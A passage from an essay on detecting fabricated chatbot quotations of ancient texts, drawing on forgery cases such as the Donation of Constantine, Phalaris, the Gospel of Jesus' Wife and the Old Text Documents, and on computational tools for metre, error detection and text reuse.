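The Donation of Constantine is a decree in which the emperor, supposedly cured of leprosy by Pope Sylvester, gives the pope Rome, Italy and the western provinces. Popes cited it for centuries in disputes over territory. In 1440 the scholar Lorenzo Valla, whose employer King Alfonso of Aragon had his own claims in Italy, set out to prove it false. His treatise is available in English as *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine* (1922).

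Valla noticed that the decree lists "satraps" among Constantine's great men, ahead of the Senate. Satraps governed provinces of Persia, and Valla had never read of a Roman one. The decree ranks Constantinople among the chief bishoprics of the Church, but a few paragraphs later the emperor is still planning to build the city. The decree also makes the clergy of Rome "patricians and consuls", although Rome had only two consuls at a time.

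In *The Donation of Constantine* (2001), the amateur historian Roger Pearse checks whether each argument still holds and concludes that the core of the case is sound. "Satrap" came into use for high officials at Rome around the middle of the eighth century, about when scholars think the forger was writing. Fried's *Donation of Constantine and Constitutum Constantini* (2007) includes a separate contribution on the satraps by Wolfram Brandes. A note in the 1922 edition adds a clue that Valla missed. The decree uses *retro*, which means "back" in classical Latin, to mean "still", a usage of late eighth-century Rome.

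Some of Valla's other arguments fail. Valla relied on a forged letter to show that Constantine had made his gifts to an earlier pope. Valla also ridiculed the phrase "subject to the government of the Roman church", but the standard edition of the medieval law book that preserves the decree has "glorious Rome" at that point. A copyist may have introduced the absurd wording, which is another reason to read an edition's notes before attributing an impossible word to a chatbot.

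### A Sicilian tyrant who wrote like an Athenian

A collection of 148 Greek letters bears the name of Phalaris, who ruled Acragas in Sicily in the sixth century BC. In the 1690s the essayist Sir William Temple praised the letters as among the best prose of antiquity. Richard Bentley, the royal librarian, answered in 1697 with *A Dissertation upon the Epistles of Phalaris, Themistocles, Socrates, Euripides, and Others*.

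In one letter, Phalaris expects a loan from the people of Phintia, a town founded more than 270 years after he died. In another, he gives his doctor ten pairs of Thericlean cups, named after a Corinthian potter who lived more than 120 years after him. The letters are in Attic, the dialect of Athens, but the people of his city, Acragas, spoke Doric. The letters also give sums in talents without saying which kind, and the amounts make sense only in Attic talents, each worth 2,000 Sicilian ones.

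Bentley chose these arguments because readers could check them. The style convinced him of the forgery, but he called judgements from style alone "nice and uncertain" ("nice" then meant "delicate"). As a warning, he told how Muretus, a sixteenth-century scholar, gave some verses to the great Joseph Scaliger, who published them as a fragment of an ancient tragedian. Muretus then confessed that he had written them.

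The misplaced towns, cups, sayings and literary terms that Bentley lists appear in only about twenty of the 148 letters, usually in a single phrase. A 25-word passage chosen at random would probably contain none of them. Dialect, however, shows in almost every line. "Mother" is *mētēr* in Attic and *mātēr* in Doric, and the same vowel change affects many common words, including one form of "the", so even a ten-word quotation may be long enough to test.

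Some dialect tests are easy to automate. The Coptic author Shenoute wrote in Sahidic, the southern dialect. Bohairic, the northern dialect, has a letter that Sahidic lacks, ϧ. A program can look for that letter in any quotation that a chatbot credits to Shenoute. If it's there, the words come from a later northern version or from no manuscript.

Bentley's own discussion shows how dialect can mislead. Scholars had doubted a treatise attributed to the early philosopher Ocellus because it was in ordinary Greek rather than Doric. Bentley found the same sentences quoted in Doric in an ancient anthology and correctly concluded that a copyist had converted the text. But he also declared the treatise genuine. It was the work of a forger who knew to use Doric, and modern scholars date it centuries after Ocellus.

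A genuine text can also use a name that is later than the events it describes. Ancient biographers of Pythagoras place him at Tauromenium, a town founded after his time, just as a modern writer might say that Caesar conquered France. Bentley excused the biographers, who wrote centuries later, but not a letter that mentions the same town and claims to be by a contemporary of Pythagoras. An auditor therefore has to know whether the quoted words are the narrator's own or come from a document the narrator reproduces.

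### Signs that somebody added words

Editors look for four signs of interpolation in a text that is genuine as a whole. The Gospel of John has good examples of three.

- *A break in sense that closes when the words are removed.* The story of the woman taken in adultery interrupts a dispute between Jesus and the Pharisees at a festival. Without it, the dispute continues.
- *A marginal note drawn into the text.* In chapter 5, sick people wait beside a pool, and one of them complains that he has nobody to put him in when the water moves. One verse explains that an angel stirred the water. It looks like a reader's answer to an obvious question, and the oldest manuscripts lack it.
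- *A usage foreign to the author.* The adultery story mentions "scribes", a word that John's Gospel uses nowhere else.
- *A doublet, in which the text says one thing twice.* Some manuscripts of Luke end with the disciples "praising" God and others with them "blessing" God. Later copies, which the King James Bible follows, have "praising and blessing", presumably because a copyist knew both versions and kept both.

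Each sign has innocent explanations, since authors digress, repeat themselves and use a word only once. Readers can also disagree about the first sign, a break in the thread. Valla argued that the chapters containing the Donation break the thread of the law book, and they do seem to have begun as marginal notes. But the notes to the 1922 edition point out that the chapters continue the subject of the two before them, so whoever added them put them in a sensible place.

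These signs are of little use against fabricated quotations. Nobody inserted a chatbot's invented sentence into a manuscript, so an auditor can't test whether the passage reads continuously without it. An auditor who has the surrounding text can just check whether the sentence is there. The signs are more useful when a chatbot accurately quotes an interpolation, such as the verse about the angel.

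### Ninety words about Jesus

Scholars have applied the same tests to one short passage for more than four centuries without agreeing on whether it is genuine. Josephus, a Jewish historian, finished his *Antiquities* in Rome in about AD 93. Book 18 includes the *Testimonium Flavianum*, a paragraph of about ninety Greek words on Jesus. In the manuscripts it calls him a wise man, "if indeed one ought to call him a man", declares that he was the Christ, and reports that he appeared alive on the third day after his crucifixion. Josephus never became a Christian, so he seems unlikely to have written that.

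The paragraph's position has also become an argument. Godfrey (2025), in *Josephus and Jesus, New Evidence*, lists two protests against the governor Pontius Pilate before it, and a scandal involving priests of Isis and the expulsion of Jews from Rome after it. The paragraph on Jesus describes no riot, yet the next one begins with "another" calamity for the Jews, which would follow more naturally from the second protest. But Josephus announces that calamity and then tells the Isis story first, so a digression here would not be out of character.

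The vocabulary is just as ambiguous. The paragraph describes people who "receive the truth with pleasure", and Josephus often uses the phrase "receive with pleasure" in this part of the *Antiquities*. Defenders take this as evidence that he wrote the paragraph. But the first writer to quote it is Eusebius, a fourth-century bishop who had read Josephus closely. Sceptics who suspect Eusebius of writing it point to other phrases in it that he favoured.

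Most scholars came to hold a middle view, that Josephus wrote a short neutral notice and a Christian copyist added the most pious phrases. If an editor removes three of these phrases, the rest reads smoothly. A reviewer for The Gospel Coalition, who had taught this view to students for years, names Geza Vermes and John P. Meier among the scholars who reached roughly the same conclusion.

In *Josephus and Jesus* (2025), T. C. Schmidt argues that the paragraph is substantially authentic. Schmidt relies partly on early Latin and Syriac versions in which Jesus was only "thought to be" the Christ, and reads several of the supposedly pious phrases as neutral or even unfriendly. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer now thinks the consensus might be wrong. In *T. C. Schmidt, “Josephus & Jesus”* (2025), Pearse welcomes the book and calls some of the recent doubts excessive, while Godfrey has criticised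 it in a long series of posts.

Schmidt's best new evidence comes from other witnesses, and the Greek wording alone would probably not have changed anyone's mind. If specialists can't agree on 90 words by an author whose works are well preserved, an auditor should not expect them to authenticate 25 words of a Syriac homily from the style, though they may still be able to reject the passage.

### Why editors prefer the harder reading

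When two manuscripts differ and both versions make sense, editors often choose the more difficult one. Copyists tended to replace a rare word with a common one, or an awkward statement with an easy one, and had little reason to do the reverse. The Gospel of Mark opens with a quotation from Malachi and then Isaiah. The oldest manuscripts introduce it as written "in Isaiah the prophet", and many later ones have "in the prophets". A copyist might well correct "Isaiah the prophet" to "the prophets", but would not knowingly introduce the mistake. The rule can fail, because a tired copyist can also produce a difficult version by accident.

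Language models also favour the expected word. *LAMB* (2026), which describes a language model for Latin, used a second model to repair badly scanned books, and warns that this model shifts ambiguous wording towards its own training data. A chatbot that has only partly memorised a line probably does something similar. If its version differs from the printed text and is easier, the chatbot has very likely simplified the line. But a corpus repaired by a model will have lost some difficult readings, so an accurate quotation of one of them from the printed book will seem wrong when checked against that corpus.

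The rule doesn't apply when there is only one version. Plenty of authors wrote plain sentences, and a model that has memorised a famous line will score it as entirely predictable. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026), in *Stoicheia*, offer a way round memorisation by training ten versions of an Ancient Greek model on different selections of texts. For any literary passage in their collection, at least one version was not trained on it. An auditor could use that version to measure how predictable a quotation is, then send the most predictable quotations for checking first. Nobody seems to have tried this on chatbot quotations, and I would trust a high score only to set the order of checking.

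### A line that does not scan

Latin epic verse follows a fixed pattern of heavy and light syllables called the hexameter. A syllable is heavy if it has a long vowel or ends in a consonant, and otherwise light. Each line has six feet. The first five consist of a heavy syllable followed by two light ones or one more heavy one, and the sixth has two syllables, of which the last can be either. Virgil's line about his hero's fright at the ghost scans like this, with – for heavy and ∪ for light:

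| Foot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllables | ob-sti-pu | i ste-te | runt-que co | m'et uox | fau-ci-bus | hae-sit |
| Weight | – ∪ ∪ | – ∪ ∪ | – ∪ ∪ | – – | – ∪ ∪ | – × |

The *ae* of *comae* disappears because the next word begins with a vowel. The misquotation used earlier drops *-que*, which makes the third foot *runt-co*. The next syllable is heavy, so one light syllable falls between two heavy ones, which no hexameter allows. The auditor can tell that something is wrong without finding the line in Virgil.

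Even here, the test can reject a genuine line or accept a misquoted one. A Latin dictionary gives *steterunt* a long second *e*, which Virgil shortens to fit the line, so a program that followed the dictionary strictly would reject the genuine version. And if a chatbot wrote *haeret*, "sticks", for *haesit*, "stuck", the line would still scan.

Programs can scan verse in bulk. *Pedecerto*, a free website, marks every syllable of a Latin hexameter, and *Metre as a stylometric feature in Latin hexameter poetry* (2019) describes it as highly accurate. Greek is harder because the alphabet doesn't distinguish long from short *a*, *i* and *u*. *Automatic Annotation of Ancient Greek Vowel Length* (2026) reports that marking these vowels before scanning raised a scanner's accuracy by an average of 5.8 percent.

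That scanner assigns every line one of 31 known hexameter patterns, so it would assign one to a broken line too. An auditor needs a program that can reject a line, such as the one in *Using Finite-State Machines to Automatically Scan Classical Greek Hexameter* (2021), which first checks whether the line is a valid hexameter.

Looser metres give a program fewer constraints to check. The common Sanskrit verse, the *śloka*, mainly restricts the end of each quarter. Syriac poets such as Jacob of Serugh counted syllables, twelve to a line, so a syllable count would usually reveal a missing word but not a replacement with the same number of syllables. *A Lattice-Based HMM Approach to Aruz Scansion of Ottoman Poetry* (2026) notes that a single line of Ottoman poetry often fits more than one of the fourteen metres in its inventory.

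Correct metre is weak evidence that a line is genuine, as Scaliger found out. Models can now also learn to write in metre. *Shaer* (2026) presents one that generates Arabic poems in a metre the user chooses.

### Dictionaries and improbable words

A program could look up the earliest known use of each word in a quotation and compare it with the author's dates. It would catch Phintia with a gazetteer that gives foundation dates, and probably the Thericlean cups with a dated dictionary. But it would miss "satrap" and *retro*, because both words existed in Latin long before Constantine. Only their use is wrong, and few dictionaries date each sense of a word.

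Fields with few experts also tend to have poor dictionaries. A historical dictionary of Sanskrit begun in Pune in 1948 was still on the first letter of the alphabet seventy years later. Where most of a literature is lost, a word may also be centuries older than its earliest surviving use. If a word seems too recent for the text being quoted, a program can flag it for an expert but shouldn't reject the quotation.

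Other programs look for words that don't fit their context. The best known for Greek is Logion, which Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Logion*, built to find copying errors. They trained a language model on about 70 million words of Greek, then trained it further on Michael Psellos, an eleventh-century Byzantine author. The program hides one word at a time, asks the model which words are likely there, and calculates

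ratio = probability of the written word / probability of the likeliest word within one letter of it

If the written word has a probability of 0.0001 and a word one letter away has a probability of 0.5, the program divides the first by the second, gets 0.0002, and flags the written word. The division keeps the program from flagging rare but correct words, which are improbable but have no likely alternative one letter away.

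Using a related ranking, Logion flagged one short word in an unintelligible phrase in a printed edition of Psellos. When the researchers checked the manuscript, they found that the editor had misread the word. The correct phrase means "sun after clouds is sweet".

To test Logion on a larger scale, Cowen-Breen and colleagues changed one letter in each of 615 paragraphs, always producing another real word. The program ranked the altered word as the most suspicious in its paragraph 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.7 percent when it ranked words by low probability alone.

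Real errors proved much harder to detect. Brooks, Haubold and colleagues gave an expert the 1,000 words in Psellos that a similar program had ranked as most suspicious (*An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek*, 2024). The expert spent over 100 hours on them, confirmed 217 errors and could not decide on another 237 words. Brooks and colleagues then tested several detectors on the decided cases and some random words. They measured the chance that a detector gives an error a higher score than a correct word, so guessing would get 0.5. The best detector got 0.75 on errors from digitisation, 0.71 on printing errors and 0.59 on errors by medieval scribes.

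A program had already flagged most of the correct words in this test as suspicious, which made the test unusually hard. Still, the difference makes sense, because a scribe's error that survived for centuries usually reads well. GPT-4 scored only 0.57 overall and GPT-3.5 scored 0.51. GPT-3.5 marked one correct Greek word as an error and gave a confident explanation that got the grammar wrong. Both models are now old, and their successors may do much better.

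Logion is poorly suited to detecting fabricated quotations. It looks for an unlikely word where a similarly spelled word would be more likely, but a fabrication consists of likely words throughout. It may well flag more words in a genuine, difficult sentence than in an invented one. It also worked with paragraphs averaging 230 words, about nine times the length of a typical quotation.

### How well models write ancient languages

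An anachronism can show that a quotation is fabricated, but finding none is only weak evidence that it is genuine. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 quotations are fabricated. An expert finds an impossible word or form in 10 percent of the fabrications and wrongly rejects 0.5 percent of the genuine quotations because of copyists' changes and gaps in the dictionaries. These rates are invented for illustration. The expert then rejects 24 quotations, of which 20, or 83 percent, are fabricated. Of the 976 that pass, 180 are fabricated, or 18 percent, compared with 20 percent before the test.

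The true rate depends on how well models write the language, and there is little direct evidence of that. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026), specialists assessed how well ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini translated passages by the Greek physician Galen. The translations of explanatory prose averaged 95.2 out of 100. But the models were translating out of Greek, and a person can read a language well without being able to write it.

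Two other studies come closer to composition, although filling a short gap is still much easier than writing a sentence. For *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* (2026), a palaeographer examined the wrong words that models had supplied for gaps in medieval Latin documents. The study counts any filling that suits the grammar, content and length as a valid suggestion, since nobody could show that it was wrong on a truly damaged page. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland tested their Greek model on inscriptions that scholars had edited only after its training data was collected. The model exactly restored 64.4 percent of gaps of up to ten letters.

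Cullhed and Thörn Cleland also had an open model translate 676,000 Latin passages into Ancient Greek as extra training material. In the last stage of training, they reduced the weight of these translations first, which suggests that they trusted them least, but the Greek was evidently good enough to use. They have published the translations, labelled as synthetic, so these could also cause false matches if the label gets lost.

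In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), two scholars scored 150 poems by three models. They rated the quality of Qwen's poems well above that of DeepSeek's and Gemma's, whereas models acting as judges had rated the three nearly equal. But a poem can be mediocre without containing any error that proves a machine wrote it, and many genuine Tang poems are mediocre too.

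No comparable test seems to exist for Sanskrit, Syriac or Coptic. Models are trained on far less Coptic than Latin, so they probably make more mistakes in it, which gives an expert a better chance of finding a mistake in a fabricated sentence. A program that checks letters specific to a dialect, or whether articles agree with nouns, could catch some of these mistakes without an expert. It would have to allow for the irregular spelling common in Coptic manuscripts, and it will catch fewer fabrications as models improve.

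## Detecting text pieced together from known passages

A fabricated quotation can pass every test of grammar and period if its maker copied most of the words from a genuine text. Forgers with a weak grasp of a language have rearranged borrowed phrases to say something new. An auditor can expose such a patchwork by searching a corpus for each phrase separately, as long as the corpus contains the works that the forger borrowed from, even if it lacks the work that the quotation supposedly comes from.

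### Thirty-three words of Coptic

In September 2012 Karen King, a historian of Christianity at Harvard, presented a piece of papyrus the size of a business card at a conference in Rome. Its owner had asked to remain anonymous. Smithsonian magazine's *The Inside Story of a Controversial New Text About Jesus* put the Coptic text at 33 words, about as long as many chatbot quotations. Its fourth line read "Jesus said to them, 'My wife" before the papyrus broke off. King called the fragment the Gospel of Jesus' Wife.

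Roger Bagnall, a leading papyrologist, told the Boston Globe that he saw nothing suspect in the handwriting, language or content, as Grondin (2012) recounts in *A Question of Content*. Three days after the announcement, the NT Blog (2012) published an article by Francis Watson, a New Testament scholar at Durham, who argued that the text was a patchwork of phrases from the Gospel of Thomas. Andrew Bernhard, an independent scholar, and several others worked out the details online over the next three weeks.

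| Line | Rough sense | Source in Thomas | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "my mother gave me life" | Saying 101 | A grammatical marker is missing |
| 2 | "The disciples said to Jesus" | Saying 12 | Nothing |
| 3 | "deny. Mary is (not?) worthy of it" | Sayings 80 and 81 | "Mary" is new |
| 4 | "Jesus said to them, 'My wife" | Saying 12 | "My wife" is new |
| 5 | "she will be able to be my disciple" | Saying 101 | "He" became "she", and "not" is gone |
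| 6 | "no wicked man brings" | Saying 45 | Two phrases run together |
| 7 | "I am with her" | Saying 30 | "Him" became "her" |

Line 6 delayed the argument for a few days because King's team had read a rare word in it and translated the line as "Let wicked people swell up". Coptic manuscript scholars Alin Suciu and Hugo Lundhaug showed that the word was probably a misspelling of the ordinary verb "bring", which Thomas uses in saying 45. King's team had taken the rare word and two missing letters elsewhere as signs that the scribe knew Coptic well. Watson's side thought the scribe was a beginner, so they had to explain the missing letters another way.

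### A typing error from 2002

Michael Grondin, who wrote that account of the debate, had also published an edition of Thomas on his website with an English word under each Coptic one. Somebody who knew hardly any Coptic could use it to find phrases. The first line of the fragment lacks a marker, the letter *m*, that Coptic needs before "life" to show that life is what the mother gave. Bernhard, in a summary on the NT Blog, compares the mistake to writing "She played the dog for me", without "with". Grondin's web pages have included the marker since 1997, but he accidentally dropped it from a PDF version he posted in November 2002.

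This was suggestive but not conclusive, since King had found four similar omissions in personal letters from the fourth century. Bernhard's journal article, *The Gospel of Jesus' Wife* (2015), lists the missing marker as one of five suspicious features. The first line also breaks a word where the manuscript of Thomas does. Line 4 lacks *je*, a small word that introduces speech. Grondin's edition prints it at the start of the next line, where a copyist could easily overlook it. In line 6, a relative clause follows the wrong kind of noun, and a single verb has two prefixes, as in "Let no wicked man does bring". The line makes sense only to someone reading Grondin's English words in order. Each feature could have an innocent explanation, but five in a seven-line text are harder to explain that way.

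In April 2014, Bernhard and Mark Goodacre, who runs the NT Blog, noticed that Smithsonian had quoted seven words of an English translation that the owner had sent to King: "Jesus said this to them: My wife". Nothing in the Coptic line means "this", but Grondin had put "this" under *je* to fill the space. They concluded that the owner's whole translation must depend on Grondin's English, a prediction that Bernhard could not yet check. He posted their observation online.

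King released the owner's full translation on 27 August 2015. Bernhard (2015), in a blog post also called *The Gospel of Jesus' Wife*, compared it with Grondin's edition line by line. Line 1 of the translation includes "for", which translates a word found in Thomas but not in the papyrus. Line 3 has "abdicate", Grondin's unusual choice for a verb that normally means "deny". Line 5 repeats his mistake of using "can" instead of "will be able to". Bernhard (2017) notes in *Postscript* that Grondin could not have copied the owner's translation, because it was not public until 2015.

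The translation reached King by June 2011, more than a year before Watson's article, yet its writer already knew which sayings of Thomas matched each line. Finding those matches took a group of specialists three weeks. An honest owner with a genuine papyrus and little Coptic might also have used Grondin's edition to translate it, but would have needed to find the matches first. Together with the typing error, this makes an ancient author very unlikely.

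### What the laboratories tested

In April 2014 the *Harvard Theological Review* published King's article with several laboratory reports. Radiocarbon dating placed the papyrus between 659 and 869, and the ink was consistent with ancient inks. "All of the evidence points to it being ancient," King told reporters, according to National Geographic.

*Material Criteria and their Clues for Dating* (2015) confirms that the papyrus is probably ancient, but finds the laboratory tests of little value. Dealers sell blank scraps of old papyrus, and anyone can make carbon ink from an ancient recipe. The tests could have exposed a careless forger, but they could not show when somebody wrote the words. Rabin and Hahn, who specialise in analysing inks and writing materials, call using the tests for that purpose a misuse of materials analysis.

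The laboratory reports also published some images of a second fragment from the same owner, part of the Gospel of John, which helped the case for forgery. Within weeks Christian Askeland, another Coptic specialist, recognised that its text came from Herbert Thompson's 1924 edition. The forger had copied every other line of Thompson's text, so the fragment shared seventeen line breaks with the edition. The pattern failed only where the forger had to turn two pages. The handwriting appeared to be the same as on the Jesus' Wife fragment.

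In June 2016 the journalist Ariel Sabar reported in The Atlantic that the papyrus belonged to Walter Fritz, a German living in Florida, and cast doubt on the papers supposedly documenting its origin. King responded that this "tips the balance towards forgery", words her dean repeated in *Statement from HDS Dean David N. Hempton* (2016). She still wanted scientific proof or a confession before calling the finding definitive (PaleoJudaica, 2016), and Fritz has not confessed. The journal refused to retract her article, according to Retraction Watch's *Coptic cop-out?*. Sabar later reported in *A Scholarly Screw-Up of Biblical Proportions* that two of the article's three reviewers had believed the papyrus was a fake. The third was Bagnall, who had helped King draft the article and had warned the editors that he was too involved to review it.

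By 2015 most specialists considered the fragment a forgery because of its wording, whereas King changed her mind because of its ownership history. A chatbot's quotation has no papyrus that can be dated and no owner who can be investigated, so its wording is the only evidence.

### Yan Ruoqu and the Old Text chapters

Chinese scholars traced phrases in this way on a much larger scale, without computers. In the early fourth century AD, an official named Mei Ze presented the imperial court with a copy of the Book of Documents, a collection of speeches by early kings and their ministers. His copy included twenty-five chapters that the standard version lacked. These "Old Text" chapters supposedly descended from a copy hidden in a wall of Confucius's house, and for centuries candidates for government office had to study them.

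Scholars had doubted the Old Text chapters since the twelfth century, partly because they were easier to read than other chapters supposedly from the same period. Yan Ruoqu (1636–1704) spent about thirty years searching older books for each phrase in them. His most damaging result concerned sixteen characters that Confucian philosophers treated as the core of the sages' teaching. They warn that the human mind is precarious and the mind of the Way subtle, and advise the ruler to be discerning and single-minded and to "hold fast to the mean". Yan found the opening in the works of the philosopher Xunzi, who credits it to a "Classic of the Way", although he regularly names the Documents when he quotes from it. The ending is in the *Analects* of Confucius. The advice in between echoes Xunzi's own discussion of the saying.

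A match does not show which text came first. Defenders of the chapters could argue that the older books were quoting the Documents, as some openly were. Yan therefore looked for places where the borrower had misunderstood the source. In the *Zuo Tradition*, a chronicle from about the fourth century BC, a duke quotes a lost chapter's line about a minister who worked to sow virtue, then remarks that people submit to virtue. Yan read the remark as the duke's own, but the Old Text chapter includes it in the ancient speech. Classical Chinese had no quotation marks, so a compiler collecting old quotations could easily have copied the duke's remark along with the line he quoted. It is hard to see how the mistake could have arisen in the other direction.

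Bamboo slips from around 300 BC, which Tsinghua University in Beijing acquired in 2008, later supported Yan. They preserve an early version of one of the disputed chapters. This version and the Old Text version share a sentence that other ancient works quote, but the two otherwise differ. The compiler had put genuine quotations into a new context, so someone who checked only those sentences would have accepted them.

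### From phrases to a map of sources

An auditor can apply the same method to a chatbot's quotation in the original language.

1. Split the quotation into overlapping phrases of three to five words.
2. Search for each phrase with the methods used for whole quotations, allowing for changes of ending and pronoun.
3. Set aside phrases that occur in many works, such as "Jesus said to them".
4. Record where the others come from, and note any that stand close together in a single work.
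5. Examine the joins between phrases for broken grammar, and list the words that have no source.
6. Where editions or translations of the source differ, see which one the quotation follows.

A program can do the first four steps. The last two need someone who reads the language, although a program can prepare for the sixth by listing the differences between digital editions.

An error found in only one edition is weaker evidence of fabrication in a chatbot's answer than it was on the papyrus. Grondin's typing error counted against the fragment because no ancient scribe could have seen his PDF, but a chatbot may well have been trained on it. If a chatbot quotes saying 101 in Coptic without the marker, it has probably memorised a real passage along with the error, and the auditor should correct the one letter and accept the quotation. The error would count against the quotation only if the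 chatbot attributed the words to some other ancient work.

Dependence on a translation is a worse sign. Line 6 of the fragment makes sense in English but breaks the rules of Coptic. A quotation that a model translated from English back into Coptic or Syriac could show the same problem, for example by following English word order or using a word that fits only one translator's rendering. An auditor who suspects this should compare the quotation with popular English versions as well as the original.

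### Authors who borrow

Genuine authors reuse phrases too, some constantly. Shenoute's sermons are full of the Coptic Bible, so tracing half a sentence to Isaiah is no reason to doubt that Shenoute wrote it. Timo Paananen raised this objection in 2012. He applied Watson's analysis to Papyrus Köln 255, a fragment of an early gospel that scholars accept as ancient, and argued that the method would make it look like a fake too.

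One attempt to answer the objection with arithmetic fails. Depuydt (2014), in *The Alleged Gospel of Jesus's Wife*, imagines an urn of 10,000 Coptic phrases, consisting of 100 different phrases that each occur 100 times. The chance of drawing six particular phrases in six draws is

(1/100)⁶ = 1 in 1,000,000,000,000

and Depuydt presents this as the probability that the fragment has no connection with Thomas. But nobody named the six phrases in advance. The relevant number is the chance that six phrases from an unrelated Christian dialogue would all turn up somewhere in Thomas. If half of all such phrases occur there, it is (1/2)⁶, or one in 64. Even that treats the phrases as independent, although a writer who mentions disciples is also likely to mention Jesus.

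Grondin gives a better reason for suspicion: the borrowed phrases come from a few sayings, and often from neighbouring lines. Bernhard says the sources for each line of the fragment fit on one laptop screen with the PDF open at normal size. Someone copying from a page tends to use whatever is in view, while an author who knows the text by heart draws on all of it.

Watson also noted that when one gospel writer reworks another, as Matthew does with Mark, he usually tells the same story in noticeably different words. The fragment instead uses the same words to construct a different conversation. This isn't a reliable sign of forgery, because some ancient poets did the same thing openly. In the fourth century, the Roman poet Proba retold parts of the Bible entirely in lines and half-lines of Virgil. But her verses scan and her sentences are coherent, while the fragment's grammar breaks down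 where its pieces meet. Such breaks, and borrowing from a source written after the supposed author's time, are therefore better evidence of forgery than the amount of borrowing.

### Labelling every word

An auditor still needs to know how much borrowing is normal. *Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation* (Schelb, Wittweiler and Revellio, 2026) provides figures for Latin. It describes each borrowing in the *Loci Similes* collection with an edit script, which links every word of the later passage to a word in the source, or to none, and labels what happened to it.

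In the *Aeneid*, for example, Aeneas presses his care down in his heart. In Valerius Flaccus, a character presses down his fears. The edit script labels *corde*, "heart", as copied. It labels the change from *premebat*, "he pressed", to *prementem*, "pressing", as inflected, and *metus*, "fears", as a substitution for *curam*, "care". Virgil's *sub*, "under", has no counterpart, so the script marks it as deleted. Other labels cover words the later author added and phrases that announce a quotation, such as *ut ait Maro*, "as Virgil says".

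Of the 6,250 links between words, 77.2 percent are copies, 13.9 percent inflections and 8.0 percent substitutions. But only about 16 percent of the words in the borrowing passages have a source, with roughly 23 percent in verbatim references and 8 percent in allusions. In the Jesus' Wife fragment, almost everything except "Mary" and "my wife" has a source, a far higher share. The comparison is rough because the figures are for Latin passages, each matched with one source at a time, while the fragment draws on several sayings.

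Schelb and colleagues then trained a model to write the scripts. It matches each word of the later passage to a source word, or to none, and names the operation in the same step. Its links scored an F1 of 94.3 out of 100, compared with 69.0 for a program that only links identical words. It scored lower on naming the operation, with 78.4 for inflections and 53.6 for substitutions. On pairs of unrelated passages, it produced a false link about once in every five or six pairs. Most of its errors were about whether a word had a source. It failed to link *miseros nautas* to *miseris nautis*, two forms of "wretched sailors", but linked the unrelated words for "legs" and "oxen".

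The scripts also helped to find the right source. For each borrowing passage, a simple classifier ranked 100 candidate sources. Using only counts from the scripts, it placed 94.0 percent of the true sources in the top ten, up from 89.6 percent with a similarity score. A patchwork detector could use the same counts and add up the linked words across several sources.

The method needs little expert work. The model was first trained on 25,000 artificial pairs, which a program made by copying, inflecting and replacing words in real Latin. It then selected for correction the real pairs on which its predictions were least certain. After 200 corrections it scored 84.6, against 84.4 for a version trained on all the annotated pairs. The corrections were simulated using existing annotations. One person had made these, so nobody knows how far a second expert would agree with them. The model also relies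 on a Latin language model and Latin dictionaries. A Syriac or Coptic version would need equivalents, which would probably take longer to build than the 200 corrections would take to make.

### How often an invention has pieces to find

Phrase tracing has already worked on a chatbot's answer. Gemini gave "Now begins our cave life" as the opening of Setsuko's diary, and Sand found the phrase in a soldier's diary. The mention of a cave was a good clue, since Setsuko was a girl in the Shizuoka countryside and did not live in one. But the soldier's diary accounts for only those five words. The rest of Gemini's answer has no known source, so tracing would not have exposed it.

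Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, offers a larger sample, although it consists of references and not quotations. The company GPTZero had scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found 100 invented references in 53 of them. Ansari sorted these by what was wrong with them:

| What the reference contained | Number |
|---|---|
| No overlap with any real work | 66 |
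| Real and false details mixed | 27 |
| A working identifier that belongs to another paper | 4 |
| Unfilled placeholders, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 |
| A plausible title that does not exist | 1 |

One of the mixed references listed nine authors who really had published together in 2020, but its title, volume and page numbers were wrong. By tracing the names, an auditor would find the real paper. Tracing would not help with most of the other references. One of the 66 was titled "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments". "Deep learning techniques" occurs in thousands of papers, so an auditor would learn no more from finding it than from finding "Jesus said to them".

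If fabricated quotations followed the same pattern, tracing could identify real material in about 31 percent of them, which is the combined share of mixed references and those with a borrowed identifier. IslamicEval suggests a similar figure, since its experts could match only about a third of the false quotations to a real verse or hadith. Neither study measured phrase tracing. Ansari classified every reference alone, and the true proportion of mixed references may be higher because a checker can easily mistake one for a careless but honest citation. The IslamicEval experts were looking for one garbled passage, not pieces of several. One third is still a reasonable guess for rare texts until somebody tests it.

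Of 200 fabrications in a batch of 1,000 quotations, tracing would then explain about 65 and find nothing distinctive in the other 135. An auditor can't treat those 135 as false for that reason alone, because a genuine sentence from an undigitised homily would usually look the same, with most of its words untraceable too.

A trace can also lead to another fabrication. One of Ansari's 66 references is to a computer-vision paper that doesn't exist. The same reference appears in the first version of a different paper, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the false reference from that version. A person could equally have copied it, or two models could have made it up independently.

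After searching a batch of quotations, a program can rank them by how many of their words come from neighbouring passages of a work other than the one the chatbot named. A Coptic scholar might find a quotation attributed to an unknown gospel near the top of the list, shown beside sayings 12, 45 and 101 of Thomas with the borrowed words marked. The scholar could probably judge it in a few minutes.

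## Measuring vocabulary and style

Phrase tracing probably leaves about two thirds of fabricated quotations unexplained. Stylometry, the statistical study of style, doesn't require finding a source. It compares a disputed text with an author's undisputed works by counting words, whereas Bentley and other critics judged by ear. It could therefore test a quotation from a lost or undigitised work if enough of the author's other writing survives. But habits of style are averages over many words, and a typical quotation is short.

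### How many new words to expect

A hapax is a word that occurs only once in an author's surviving works. In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Efron and Thisted (1976) used Shakespeare's hapaxes to estimate how many words he knew but never used. His known works run to 884,647 words and contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 are hapaxes and 4,343 occur twice.

If a random 429-word page were lost from those works, Shakespeare's recorded vocabulary would lose almost exactly the hapaxes on that page. On average there would be 14,376 × 429 / 884,647, or about seven. A newly discovered page of that length can be treated like the lost one, so it should add about seven new words.

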